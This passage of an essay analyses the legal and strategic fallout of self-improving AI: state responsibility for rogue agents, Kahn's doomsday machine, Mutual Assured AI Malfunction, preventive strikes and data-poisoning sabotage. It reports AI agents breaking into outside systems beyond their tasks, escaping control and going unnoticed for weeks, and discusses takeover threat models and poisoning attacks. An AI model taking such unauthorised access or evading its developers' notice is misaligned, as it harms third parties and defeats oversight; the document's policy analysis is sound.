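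The usual reply is that people decide to switch the AI on. Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of a cybersecurity company, says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as a task, a password or a tool. On this view, the act to attribute to a state is the decision to deploy the agent, even if nobody chose the eventual target.

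Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, develops this reply in his 2026 analysis of causation. Like Buchan, he would hold a state responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deploying an AI. He adds that the state would remain responsible even if many engineers and contractors each built a small part of the system.

Marques also considers outside interference. Suppose a government sends an AI to disable a military radar, but a hacker has secretly corrupted the AI's training data so that it attacks a hospital instead. Marques would generally still hold the government responsible, because this technique, called data poisoning, is well known to security specialists. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation.

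He supports his argument with Article 7, under which a state is responsible for organs that disobey their instructions. The comparison helps, but an AI is not an official who can exceed his authority. It seems simpler to treat the AI as equipment and the officer who launches it as the organ. Either approach largely resolves Castel and Castel's worry that victims might be unable to attribute the acts of a machine that has escaped its owner. If the government in Case A released the machine, it is responsible for the foreseeable damage even after losing control.

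In Case B, however, the same reasoning shows only that the *company* deployed the AI. If its government did not know and had no reason to know, there may be no state responsible for the blackout. The same gap would exist if a rogue employee had blacked out the grid by hand, so the AI's autonomy did not create it. The victims could sue the company under national law, but courts have not settled how such claims should work. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times, says some people would make a company pay whenever its agent escapes and does damage, while others would first ask whether the company had been careless.

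Governments have closed a similar gap for spacecraft. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state bears international responsibility for its private companies' activities in space, and a 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. A treaty like this for AI would make the United States answer for OpenAI's agents much as it answers for SpaceX's rockets, and the countries with the largest AI companies would have the most to pay.

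## Kahn's doomsday machine and what makes a weapon provocative

Turchin and Denkenberger think a government that fears a rival's AI might attack while engineers are still building it. They write that a declared attempt to build an AI able to take over the world would provoke other countries, and they compare it to Herman Kahn's doomsday machine. A weapon is provocative in this sense if it gives a rival a strong motive to attack. That is a judgement about strategy, and international law has no category for provocative weapons.

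Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the air force. He described the machine in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, and Air Force Magazine reprinted part of the chapter as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Many strategists assumed that any nuclear war would be total and automatic. Kahn used the machine to take their assumption to an extreme and show what was wrong with it, and he did not want anyone to build it.

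### The three machines

Kahn divided deterrence into three types, which he also set out in a RAND paper, *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960). Type I deters a direct attack on the United States. Type II uses the threat of strategic attack to deter "very provocative acts" short of a direct attack on the United States. Type III deters smaller acts of aggression by making the enemy expect a limited response that would leave it worse off.

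Kahn imagines the Doomsday Machine as a Type I deterrent. The device would cost perhaps $10 billion, and its only function would be to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the United States. If about five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would therefore kill himself and everyone he governed.

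The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the threat to Types II and III. The United States writes a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the machine's computer monitors world affairs and blows up the world if it detects a violation. Kahn jokes that Americans could then stop thinking about defence. But he expects the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

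The Homicide Pact Machine is less extreme. Each country arranges things so that a nuclear attack automatically destroys both. Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, a page of quotations copied from Wikiquote, has a fuller version of the passage, in which neither side "cheats" by buying forces that could protect its own society. Kahn thought humanitarians and neutral countries should prefer this machine to the Doomsday Machine. He wrote that policymakers would prefer it too, because they would rather die from the enemy's weapons than their own.

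Later summaries sometimes confuse Kahn's machines. In *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from Kahn's books, Wohlstetter (2010) says that the Homicide Pact Machine would destroy the whole world and that the plain Doomsday Machine would respond to lesser provocations. In Kahn's own text, the plain machine responds to a nuclear attack, and the Homicide Pact Machine kills only the two enemies.

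### Six traits and the problem of control

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does very well on the first three. Nothing could be more frightening than the end of human life. Enemies cannot stop the machine once they have attacked, and they have no reason to hope that an American president will lose his nerve, because the president has no decision to make.

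The machine is also fairly cheap. Ten billion dollars was roughly a fifth of US defence spending in 1960, but nobody would have to send the weapon halfway around the world. Kahn acknowledged that a coding error might set it off, but in the fuller text on Quotewise he says it minimises the chance of accidents or miscalculations. He presumably meant that governments would be extremely careful if the smallest nuclear attack would kill everyone.

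The doomsday machine fails on control for two reasons. The first is that a computer triggers it. If deterrence fails, Kahn writes, the machine kills too many people "and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. The second reason would remain even if the United States replaced the computer with a reliable switch for its leaders. Kahn thought that neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. For him, a weapon was controllable if its owners could stop it and it did not give them more power than anyone should have.

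Kahn also objected to the number of people a failure could kill. In the fuller text he considers a system that makes deterrence more reliable but multiplies the possible deaths by ten, to one or two billion. Suppose that ordinary deterrence has a 10% chance of failing and that a failure would kill 200 million people. The expected loss is 20 million. If a new system halves the chance of failure but a failure would kill 2 billion, the expected loss rises to 100 million. The new system would have to cut the chance of failure to 1% to bring the expected loss back to 20 million. Kahn thought that the West, if it saw the choice clearly, would seriously consider a less effective deterrent whose failure would be less catastrophic.

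Kahn had once worried that discussing the doomsday machine might lead some colonel to order one, but almost everyone rejected the idea. The exceptions were scientists and engineers who put too much weight on making deterrence as strong as possible. It troubled Kahn that more than a few of them seemed attracted to the machine.

### What the citation leaves out

Turchin and Denkenberger cite Kahn for the statement that creating a doomsday machine may be even more provocative than starting a nuclear war. Kahn reported that "many people" considered building the machine "the most provoking thing short of an attack" that an opponent could do, while "some" found it more provoking than an attack because it might kill so many people.

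The 2018 version keeps the second opinion and drops the first, which was apparently the more common one. It also turns a report of what some people thought into a claim about doomsday machines. The change from "an attack" to "starting a nuclear war" matters less, because Kahn was mainly discussing nuclear attacks. But if building the machine is less provocative than an attack, a rival can reasonably respond with something short of war. If building it is worse than starting a nuclear war, even a nuclear strike on the builder could look moderate.

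Turchin and Denkenberger also omit Kahn's account of how the Soviets would respond. In the reprinted passage, the Soviets first build a machine of their own, and Kahn doesn't mention them bombing the American one. Turchin and Denkenberger use the comparison to introduce a prediction of preventive strikes, but Kahn's example supports predicting an arms race much better than it supports predicting an attack.

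Kahn worried about provoking a first strike, but his clearest warnings concern forces more ordinary than the doomsday machine. In passages that Wohlstetter quotes, Kahn warns against making an enemy so anxious that it concludes "better a fearful end than an endless fear". He wrote that most experts on the Soviet Union agreed the Soviets might strike if they thought an American strike was coming. He thought easily destroyed weapons were especially dangerous because the enemy would be tempted to attack while it could, and would fear that their owner would use them before losing them.

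A better argument for the 2018 chapter would have been that self-improving AI gives both its owner and a rival a reason to act early. An AI data centre is hard to defend against missiles, and the system inside it may become far more powerful if nobody interferes, so a rival has a reason to attack early. The owner knows this and has a reason to use the AI before it is ready, which gives the rival another reason to hurry.

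### Comparing the machine with a self-improving AI

The comparison works best for Case A, in which a government builds an AI to seize a rival's power grid, banks and communications. Such an AI could be as frightening as Kahn's machine if it might escape and harm everyone, including the people who built it. But experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon, and a government that doubts that it is has less reason to be provoked by such an AI than by a doomsday bomb, whose effects anyone can understand.

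Self-improving AI most closely resembles Kahn's doomsday machine in the problem of control. An AI that rewrites itself may do things that its makers did not intend and cannot stop, which was Kahn's worry about the computer. If the AI obeys perfectly, his worry about the switch remains, because a few officials might gain enormous power over the rest of the world, so making the AI obedient might not reassure a rival.

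The risk of accident is probably greater with AI than with Kahn's machine. His machine could sit idle for decades, only monitoring its sensors, but engineers have to keep running and changing an AI to improve it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Those incidents were far less serious than a doomsday machine going off, but they happened in about a year of ordinary commercial work.

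AI could also produce the same sort of race. Kahn's two criminal codes each outlaw the other side's machine. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the first superintelligent AI would have to stop every other project from producing a rival, and that two such AIs would face the same conflict as Kahn's two codes. They also imagine AIs blackmailing each other with doomsday weapons whose conditions cannot all be met, like two drivers racing towards each other who have both thrown away their steering wheels.

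Kahn's Doomsday Machine and Case A's AI differ most in their purpose. Kahn's machine only deters. It gives its owner no territory or money, and an enemy that never attacks has nothing to fear from it except a mistake. Case A's AI is supposed to take control of the rival's infrastructure, so the rival cannot make itself safe by behaving well. The AI is more provocative than the Doomsday Machine in that respect.

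A deterrent also works only if the adversary knows it exists. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed Kahn's idea, the Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when a bomber sent by a rogue American officer sets it off. Unlike a doomsday machine, an AI could still be useful to its owner if kept secret, because it could design weapons or break into networks.

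Most self-improving AI also has peaceful uses. In Case B, a company trains a general-purpose model that could do everything Case A's AI is meant to do, but sells it to ordinary customers. A rival may see this as less hostile and want to buy or copy the model. Kahn expected his machine to fail any serious budget review, but companies spend far more on AI because they hope to profit from its peaceful uses. He thought the main practical reason neither superpower would build the machine was that both were broadly satisfied with the status quo. But even satisfied countries have plenty of reasons to build AI, such as better medicines and faster growth.

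Turchin and Denkenberger predict strikes only if rivals think the project might succeed. Few governments would risk a war over Case C, in which a private group announces that it will take over the world. This case sounds the most provocative, but the local police could arrest the group.

### The doomsday machines that governments built

Kahn was confident that neither superpower would build his machine. Some of his contemporaries, including the MIT scientist Jerome Wiesner, were less sure. In his foreword to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus* that included an essay by Kahn, Wiesner called the machines "somewhat far-fetched", but added that engineers could now build almost any weapon they could think of and that the logic of the arms race seemed to require them to build it.

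In *Omnicide*, Daniel Ellsberg, who was Kahn's colleague at RAND and helped draft American plans for nuclear war, argues that the United States and Russia each have an actual doomsday machine. Each is a system of weapons, sensors, plans and trained people, rather than buried bombs wired to a computer, and it could destroy civilisation if someone mistook a false alarm for an attack. Land-based missiles make this more likely because an enemy could destroy them on the ground, so both countries keep them ready to launch within minutes.

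Most of the deaths would come from nuclear winter, which scientists first described in 1983. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for a decade or more. Ellsberg expects harvests to fail worldwide and nearly everyone to starve within a year or two. American military chiefs had predicted that their plans of the early 1960s would kill about 600 million people, but he thinks the smoke would have killed almost all of the 3 billion then alive. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would last, so the upper end of his estimate is uncertain.

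If Ellsberg is even roughly right, Kahn was correct that nobody would choose to build a doomsday machine but wrong that nobody would end up with one. Ellsberg says the United States did not set out to acquire one. Officials approved bombers, missiles and war plans one at a time and did not account for the smoke. This resembles Case B more than Case A. A company might also build something that threatens everyone while only ever approving one better product at a time.

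Ellsberg says that one country's doomsday machine gives its enemy no tangible incentive to have one, while Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build theirs. Both may be right, because Kahn's machine, unlike Ellsberg's, came with demands, and a country that has to obey a hostile computer has a reason to want its own.

For decades, each superpower could see that the other's nuclear arsenal was capable of destroying it, but neither attacked, probably because the arsenals were finished and an attack would have been suicidal. An unfinished AI may provoke a rival almost as much as a finished one, but it does not yet protect its owner. A rival would therefore be most tempted to attack while the AI is being built.

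### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-developed theory of such attacks, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on mutual assured destruction. It argues that any state racing to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that once every state knows this, none will try to dominate that way.

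Hendrycks and colleagues start from the danger to the rival. A state with the only superintelligence might learn to track every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile, leaving other countries unable to retaliate. If that state lost control of its AI, the rival might still be destroyed. They also think competition could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A rival would bear the AI risk without having agreed to it.

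They expect the danger to grow quickly if AI research becomes fully autonomous, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted work. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country a few months behind might suddenly be years behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues then describe how a rival could respond, from the mildest measures to the most severe. Spies could read the developers' messages. Hackers or insiders could secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, the rival could openly attack a data centre's computers, its cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step would be missile strikes, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. After that, the rival could threaten targets unrelated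 to AI.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the AI policy think tank IAPS, reduces the theory to three premises. Delaney treats the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, but says the logic applies to any pair of rivals.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this a probability of about 70%.
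2. If so, China will sabotage American AI. He puts this at about 60%.
3. If China does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He puts this at about 60% as well.

Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he multiplies them and gets about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, not measurements, but they show how quickly the theory weakens when each step is only likely. If the three premises were each 80% likely, MAIM would have only about an even chance of working.

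Delaney's 25% may slightly understate the case for deterrence. He counts the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. But if the United States held back from racing because it feared sabotage, MAIM would have worked without any attacks to count. Delaney recognises this possibility, but his second premise leaves it out.

### Whether a rival would see the danger

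A very large AI project is hard to hide completely. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites could easily spot a giant government compound in the desert, and that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies out.

But seeing a data centre does not reveal what it is training, because the same chips could be answering customers' questions or running Case A's AI. Even good spies would struggle to predict what an unprecedented system could do. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If those sceptics are wrong, China may not recognise the danger in time.

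Sometimes a developer does not know what its own AI has done, so spies have nothing to find. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that one of its agents had got into an Australian Medicare server. A spy who read every message at the company in July would presumably have learned nothing about it.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. An AI could examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the owner was breaking an agreement, so the inspectors would learn no commercial secrets. They admit this is speculative. Both countries would have to trust the AI inspector, which might be no easier than trusting each other.

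### Whether there is a clear point at which to act

AI self-improvement happens gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The share of Anthropic's measured AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and no month in between was an obvious time for China to attack. Delaney warns that the United States could take many small steps, none large enough to justify sabotage.

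He also gives the main reply, that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a member shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would shoot. A rival could also make its limits clear by starting with small attacks and waiting for a response.

However, a small attack works as a warning only if the victim notices it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training is unpredictable and a failed run might look like bad luck. A victim that blames bad luck may start again without realising that anyone has warned it. Engineers might also make the opposite mistake and blame a foreign government for an ordinary bug, and their own government might retaliate.

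### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage is most likely to work if a project depends on a few huge data centres. An owner could move them underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling would be difficult, and saboteurs could attack during construction. Delaney adds that even the suspicion of hidden malicious code might stop an army from trusting its own AI.

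The developer can recover, though, by keeping spare copies of the model and spreading training across many sites. If self-improvement reduces the number of chips it needs, each data centre also becomes less important. A six-month delay would matter a great deal to a rival seven months behind, but not to one five years behind, which would have to repeat the sabotage for years against a developer that was improving its defences.

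The strategy's goals also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists, but MAIM works only if foreign governments can still break in. Delaney says MAIM's supporters might therefore advise companies against adopting the highest level of cybersecurity. Companies could try to keep out terrorists but not skilled states. However, a thief could then buy or copy a state's hacking tools, and few companies would agree to stay vulnerable to China for the sake of stability.

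### Whether it would escalate

The United States might answer sabotage with force, particularly if Chinese missiles hit American soil. Delaney points out that no two nuclear-armed countries have fought a major direct war, and he thinks fear of such a war could stop China from going beyond hacking. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armies, so an attack meant to stop one training run could look like the start of a much larger war.

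Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each level of sabotage means, and to build data centres far from cities. An attack on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, but that might also make it more tempting.

Judged by Kahn's six traits, sabotage under MAIM is much more controllable than a doomsday machine, because leaders can choose a small attack and stop after it. For the same reason, it is less frightening and far from inexorable. A developer that expects to lose only six months of work may take the chance. To frighten a determined government, the saboteur might have to threaten something close to war, which would bring back the danger that MAIM is supposed to avoid.

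Even if MAIM worked, people could reasonably disagree about whether they wanted it. Delaney compares a shared slowdown with an American race to superintelligence and with a nuclear war that begins over sabotage. Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone may accept a considerable risk of war to delay it, while someone who thinks engineers will probably make it safe should accept much less.

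### The losing side and secrecy

Turchin and Denkenberger's simpler reason for expecting a strike is Kasparov's chess rule that the side losing its advantage must attack. The rule, which players usually credit to the nineteenth-century champion Wilhelm Steinitz, is advice for a player whose lead is temporary. Russia and China, which they describe as weaker in AI, have no AI lead to lose. But both have nuclear weapons that could destroy the United States, and a superintelligence might make those weapons useless. The rule makes more sense if the advantage they fear losing is their nuclear one.

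Even then, chess is a poor guide, because one player's loss is the other's gain and neither can end the game with a partial concession. But a government falling behind can copy its rival, steal the rival's model or negotiate a slowdown. Delaney thinks China may count on catching up in this way, since a country close behind has no need to attack. He suggests that Russia has more reason for sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI, which fits Turchin and Denkenberger's choice of Russia as the more likely attacker.

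Turchin and Denkenberger distrust this reasoning when it comes from a machine. Earlier in the chapter, they list advising commanders "to strike first now or lose forever" as one way a military AI might fail catastrophically. If that reasoning is a malfunction in an AI, it would also be a mistake for a government. The prediction could still come true, because governments do make such mistakes, but the chess rule does not show that they have to make them.

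Governments and thinkers have considered preventive strikes before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear weapons. These examples show that leaders can resist the temptation to strike first even when the stakes are very high.

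The leaders of an AI project may also hide it because they fear a strike. Turchin and Denkenberger think this could help or harm efforts to make AI safe. Secrecy might protect the researchers from rushed competitors, but it would also keep outsiders from finding mistakes in the researchers' work.

Secrecy's effect on provocation is just as mixed. A rival will not attack a project it knows nothing about, so secrecy may keep the peace for a while. But if the rival discovers the project when the AI is almost finished, it may decide that it has no time for mild sabotage. The owner's silence will also look like evidence of bad intentions. Rumours can provoke a rival even if there is no secret project, because a government cannot easily prove that it is not training such an AI. MAIM depends on projects being visible, but the threat of sabotage gives developers a reason to hide them.

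### What governments had done by late 2026

The leading AI companies openly use their models to help build better ones, but no government seems to have acknowledged sabotaging a foreign AI project to stop this. That silence is only weak evidence that no government has hacked one, since successful sabotage might remain secret. It is much better evidence that nobody has bombed a data centre to prevent superintelligence, since a bombing would be hard to hide.

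So far, the biggest AI powers have behaved more like Kahn's Soviets, who rushed to build their own machine, than like Kasparov's chess player. This counts against the idea that self-improvement alone would provoke an attack. It does not refute Turchin and Denkenberger, who predicted strikes only against a project that seemed likely to succeed in taking over the world. Perhaps no rival yet believes that any project is close to that.

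The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US government announced on 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names suggest that the governments may have different subjects in mind.

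An incident channel could be useful in the kind of accident that worried Kahn. If an American company's model escaped and got into China's power grid, the American government could tell China that nobody had ordered the intrusion and explain how to shut the model out. China would still have to decide whether to believe this. The channel would work best if the American government learned of the escape before China did, but in the Medicare case even OpenAI was slow to find out.

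## Whether a rival may lawfully strike first

Whether a rival may lawfully attack an unfinished AI depends mainly on how close the AI's owner must be to attacking before another state may act in self-defence.

### Provocation and the right to use force

A provocative weapon gives a rival no right to attack, because the lawful grounds for force, chiefly self-defence and Security Council authorisation, do not include provocation. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression.

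Even an unlawful threat does not by itself permit force in reply. If the president in Case A threatens to black out the rival's cities, the rival may not bomb his data centre unless an armed attack has begun or, on wider readings of the law, is imminent.

The rival can do a great deal without using force. It can stop selling chips to the other country, complain to the Security Council and disconnect its own power stations from the internet. It can also build its own self-improving AI, which would be as lawful as the other country's and probably as provocative.

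### How close the attack must be

The most literal reading of Article 51 allows self-defence only after an armed attack has begun, though the attack need not have done damage yet. Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that nobody disputes a state's right to stop an attack already under way.

A wider reading includes imminent attacks. It goes back to December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments and scholars accept this formula, but Roscini says they still debate whether it is part of customary law. He thinks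 that, if it is, the expected attack must be unavoidable and so near that the victim has no time to try anything else.

Some lawyers care less about how soon an attack will come than about whether the victim has reached its last chance to prevent it. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes this idea of a "last feasible window of opportunity", which its supporters apply particularly to cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction. The experts who accepted it in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would let a victim strike early if waiting would leave it defenceless, but only if the attacker had clearly committed itself to an armed attack. Suspicion that a neighbour might attack one day would not be enough.

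Other versions use a list of factors instead. In *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), published on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, the law professor Nicholas Tsagourias quotes two such lists, one from the British think tank Chatham House and one from Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief lawyer at the British Foreign Office. The factors include how grave the attack would be, how likely it is, whether the attacker has the weapon, and whether the victim will have a later chance to stop it with less harm. Tsagourias writes that Britain, Australia and the United States have adopted this approach.

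A preventive strike, against an attack that is merely possible, has no basis in Article 51 or in general state practice, according to Roscini.

### Testing the readings on Cases A and B

Suppose the rival's spies learn in March that Case A's AI will be ready in June. The rival expects that the AI could then seize its grid, banks and communications within hours, and that the rival could not stop it. Nobody has yet ordered an attack. The rival could not lawfully strike in March under the literal reading, the *Caroline* formula or the Tallinn experts' version of the last window, because finishing a weapon does not amount to a decision to use it.

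In May the spies obtain a signed order to black out the rival's cities in September. The *Caroline* formula still forbids a strike, since four months leave plenty of time to go to the Security Council or protect the grid. The rival has a much better case under the last-window reading, because the government has committed itself to the attack and the rival will be defenceless from June. But that reading permits a strike only if May is the last chance to prevent the attack by *any* adequate means. If the rival could ruin the AI by corrupting its training data, it would have no need to bomb the data centre.

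In September, the rival learns that the blackout will begin within the hour and that only a strike on the data centre can prevent it. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence would allow the strike. Once the AI starts opening circuit breakers, a strike is lawful even under the literal reading, provided the blackout is grave enough to be an armed attack.

The AI might instead enter every substation in June and leave the power on. The Tallinn experts considered malware that an attacker plants and can trigger later. They thought an attack using it was not imminent if the attacker had only gained the ability to carry it out, but could become imminent once the attacker decided to go ahead. The rival could therefore delete the AI from its own substations at once, but would need evidence of a decision to attack before bombing the data centre.

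The last-window reading is hard to apply to self-improvement because nobody may know when the window closes. An AI due in June might become unstoppable in April, or never. A frightened rival will tend to assume the earlier date, especially if it focuses mainly on how grave the attack would be. Suppose it thinks the AI could kill 10 million people and a strike on the data centre would kill 1,000. If it compared only the expected deaths, it would strike whenever it put the chance of an attack above 1 in 10,000, a threshold that almost any powerful AI project could exceed.

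In Case B, nobody is committed to an attack, so a rival could justify striking first only under a reading of self-defence that treats capability alone as sufficient grounds. Under that reading, the United States and China could each claim self-defence for bombing the other's AI companies on the same day.

### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel argued that this was its last window to strike, because Iraq wanted to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs, and an attack once it was running would spread radioactive fallout over the city. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter.

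The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* recounts the American position that nothing showed Iraq was planning an attack, and that a state's capacity to destroy another was not a sufficient reason to use force. On that view, bombing Case B's company would be hard to justify. Case A's rival could try to distinguish Osirak by pointing to the signed order to attack, which is the kind of evidence Israel lacked.

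On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile facilities, commanders and nuclear scientists, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. Israel again told the Security Council that this was its last window of opportunity. Tsagourias considers Israel's attack lawful. He relies on Israeli intelligence, years of attacks by Iran and its allies, threats by Iranian leaders, and a statement by the head of the UN's nuclear agency that Iran was "months, not years" from a weapon. He argues that a country may be unable to defend itself after a nuclear attack, so a right of self-defence that began only then would be worthless.

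Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, disagrees in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He would require at least persuasive evidence that Iran could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it had taken concrete steps towards one, and that only force could stop it. There was no public sign of preparations for a nuclear attack, and talks were still under way when Israel struck. Another scholar, Marko Milanovic, called Israel's use of force "almost certainly illegal", according to Middle East Eye.

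Gill has the better argument, because most of the evidence that Tsagourias cites shows hostility and growing capability rather than a decision to use a bomb that Iran did not have. A rival that wanted to strike an AI project would usually have even less evidence. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but no agency inspects AI models, and a company like the one in Case B has made no threats.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They struck two days after a round of nuclear talks ended with both sides agreeing to continue, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio first described the attack as pre-emptive self-defence, according to Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury/Operation Roaring Lion*.

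In April, the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a different justification in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He said that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025, so the United States did not rely on imminence. He argued that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show again that each new operation is necessary. In a footnote, he made the last-window argument that the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack would come before the enemy obtained the weapon.

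Just Security answers that Rubinstein confuses the law of armed conflict with the law on starting a war. Under the law of armed conflict, a conflict can exist once one side captures a single soldier, so its existence cannot show who was entitled to start fighting. The American government had also repeatedly said that the June 2025 war was over.

Rubinstein's theory could be more dangerous for AI than a loose definition of imminence. Suppose two countries spend years sabotaging each other's AI companies, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts, and some of the sabotage is serious enough to count as fighting. Either country could claim that a conflict was already under way and launch missiles without any new justification. Mild sabotage that was supposed to make such a strike unnecessary would become the legal basis for it.

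Other governments' reactions to the strikes were fairly weak. France, Germany and Britain avoided calling the 2026 attack unlawful, and Australia's prime minister supported it as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Center for International Policy warns that accepting this reason would let any powerful state attack a neighbour that might one day be dangerous. Völkerrechtsblog published a similar warning about Western support for Israel in 2025. But Gill points out that silence or expressions of understanding are not evidence of a new rule. Most states treat the ban on force as a peremptory norm, which states cannot contract out of, so nearly all states would have to accept an exception before it became law.

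Gill suggests that states sometimes tolerate an unlawful strike. His possible examples include the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. He argues that in each case negotiation had almost no chance of success and the attackers limited their force to what the emergency required. States might also tolerate a strike that disabled one empty data centre just before an attack, but the state that struck could not count on it.

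### Letting an AI forecast the threat

Better forecasts might show which distant threats are real. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard would let an embodied AI, one with a physical form, lawfully authorise force against any kind of grave threat that is latent and not yet imminent. The AI in their proposal forecasts the threat rather than posing it, but a government could use it to assess a rival's AI project.

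Grimal and Pollard give the example of a threat that appears in 2021 and might become an attack in 2029. In 2021 a government can hardly say that force is its last resort, because it has eight years to try something else. They propose that the AI work through all the possible moves up to 2029 and apply the test of necessity as of that date. If only force would work, a strike in 2021 would count as a last resort. The AI would also have to consider what happens after the war and find that acting early would probably do less harm. Grimal and Pollard admit that the law does not generally allow this now and call their conclusion controversial.

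A government using AI to forecast a rival's actions would have little information about the rival's plans, and the rival might change them on learning of the forecast. Some writers compare the AI to a chess engine that calculates the opening, middle game and endgame together, but a chess engine has complete information about the board. Deeks and colleagues doubt that there is enough historical data to train such a system, and warn that a government may be unable to explain the system's recommendations. Roscini thinks necessity and proportionality depend too much on context to translate easily into code.

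The main objection would remain even if the forecast were accurate. Gill wrote, about Iran, that dropping the requirement that an attack be reasonably near would make self-defence virtually the same as preventive war. Grimal and Pollard also drop that requirement. If two rivals both used such forecasting machines, each machine might predict that the other would authorise a strike, and authorise its own first.

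### Sabotage without force

A rival might avoid the self-defence problem by stopping short of force. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn, a cyber law scholar, and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI. They focus on data poisoning, the corruption of training data, and say they are not recommending it.

Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States cannot respond in self-defence. Data poisoning is also unlikely to be a use of force, so it does not need to be justified as self-defence. It might still violate the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is free to decide. They think this depends mostly on the saboteur's intended result. For example, quietly making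 a model less accurate might be lawful, while corrupting it to force China to change a policy might not. They conclude that carefully designed sabotage might not break any rule.

The same reasoning would protect China if it poisoned an American company's data. The argument is also weaker against states that take a strict view of sovereignty, such as France.

If the sabotage does break a rule, the saboteur needs an excuse under international law. Two might fit, countermeasures and necessity. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out both, and neither permits the use of force.

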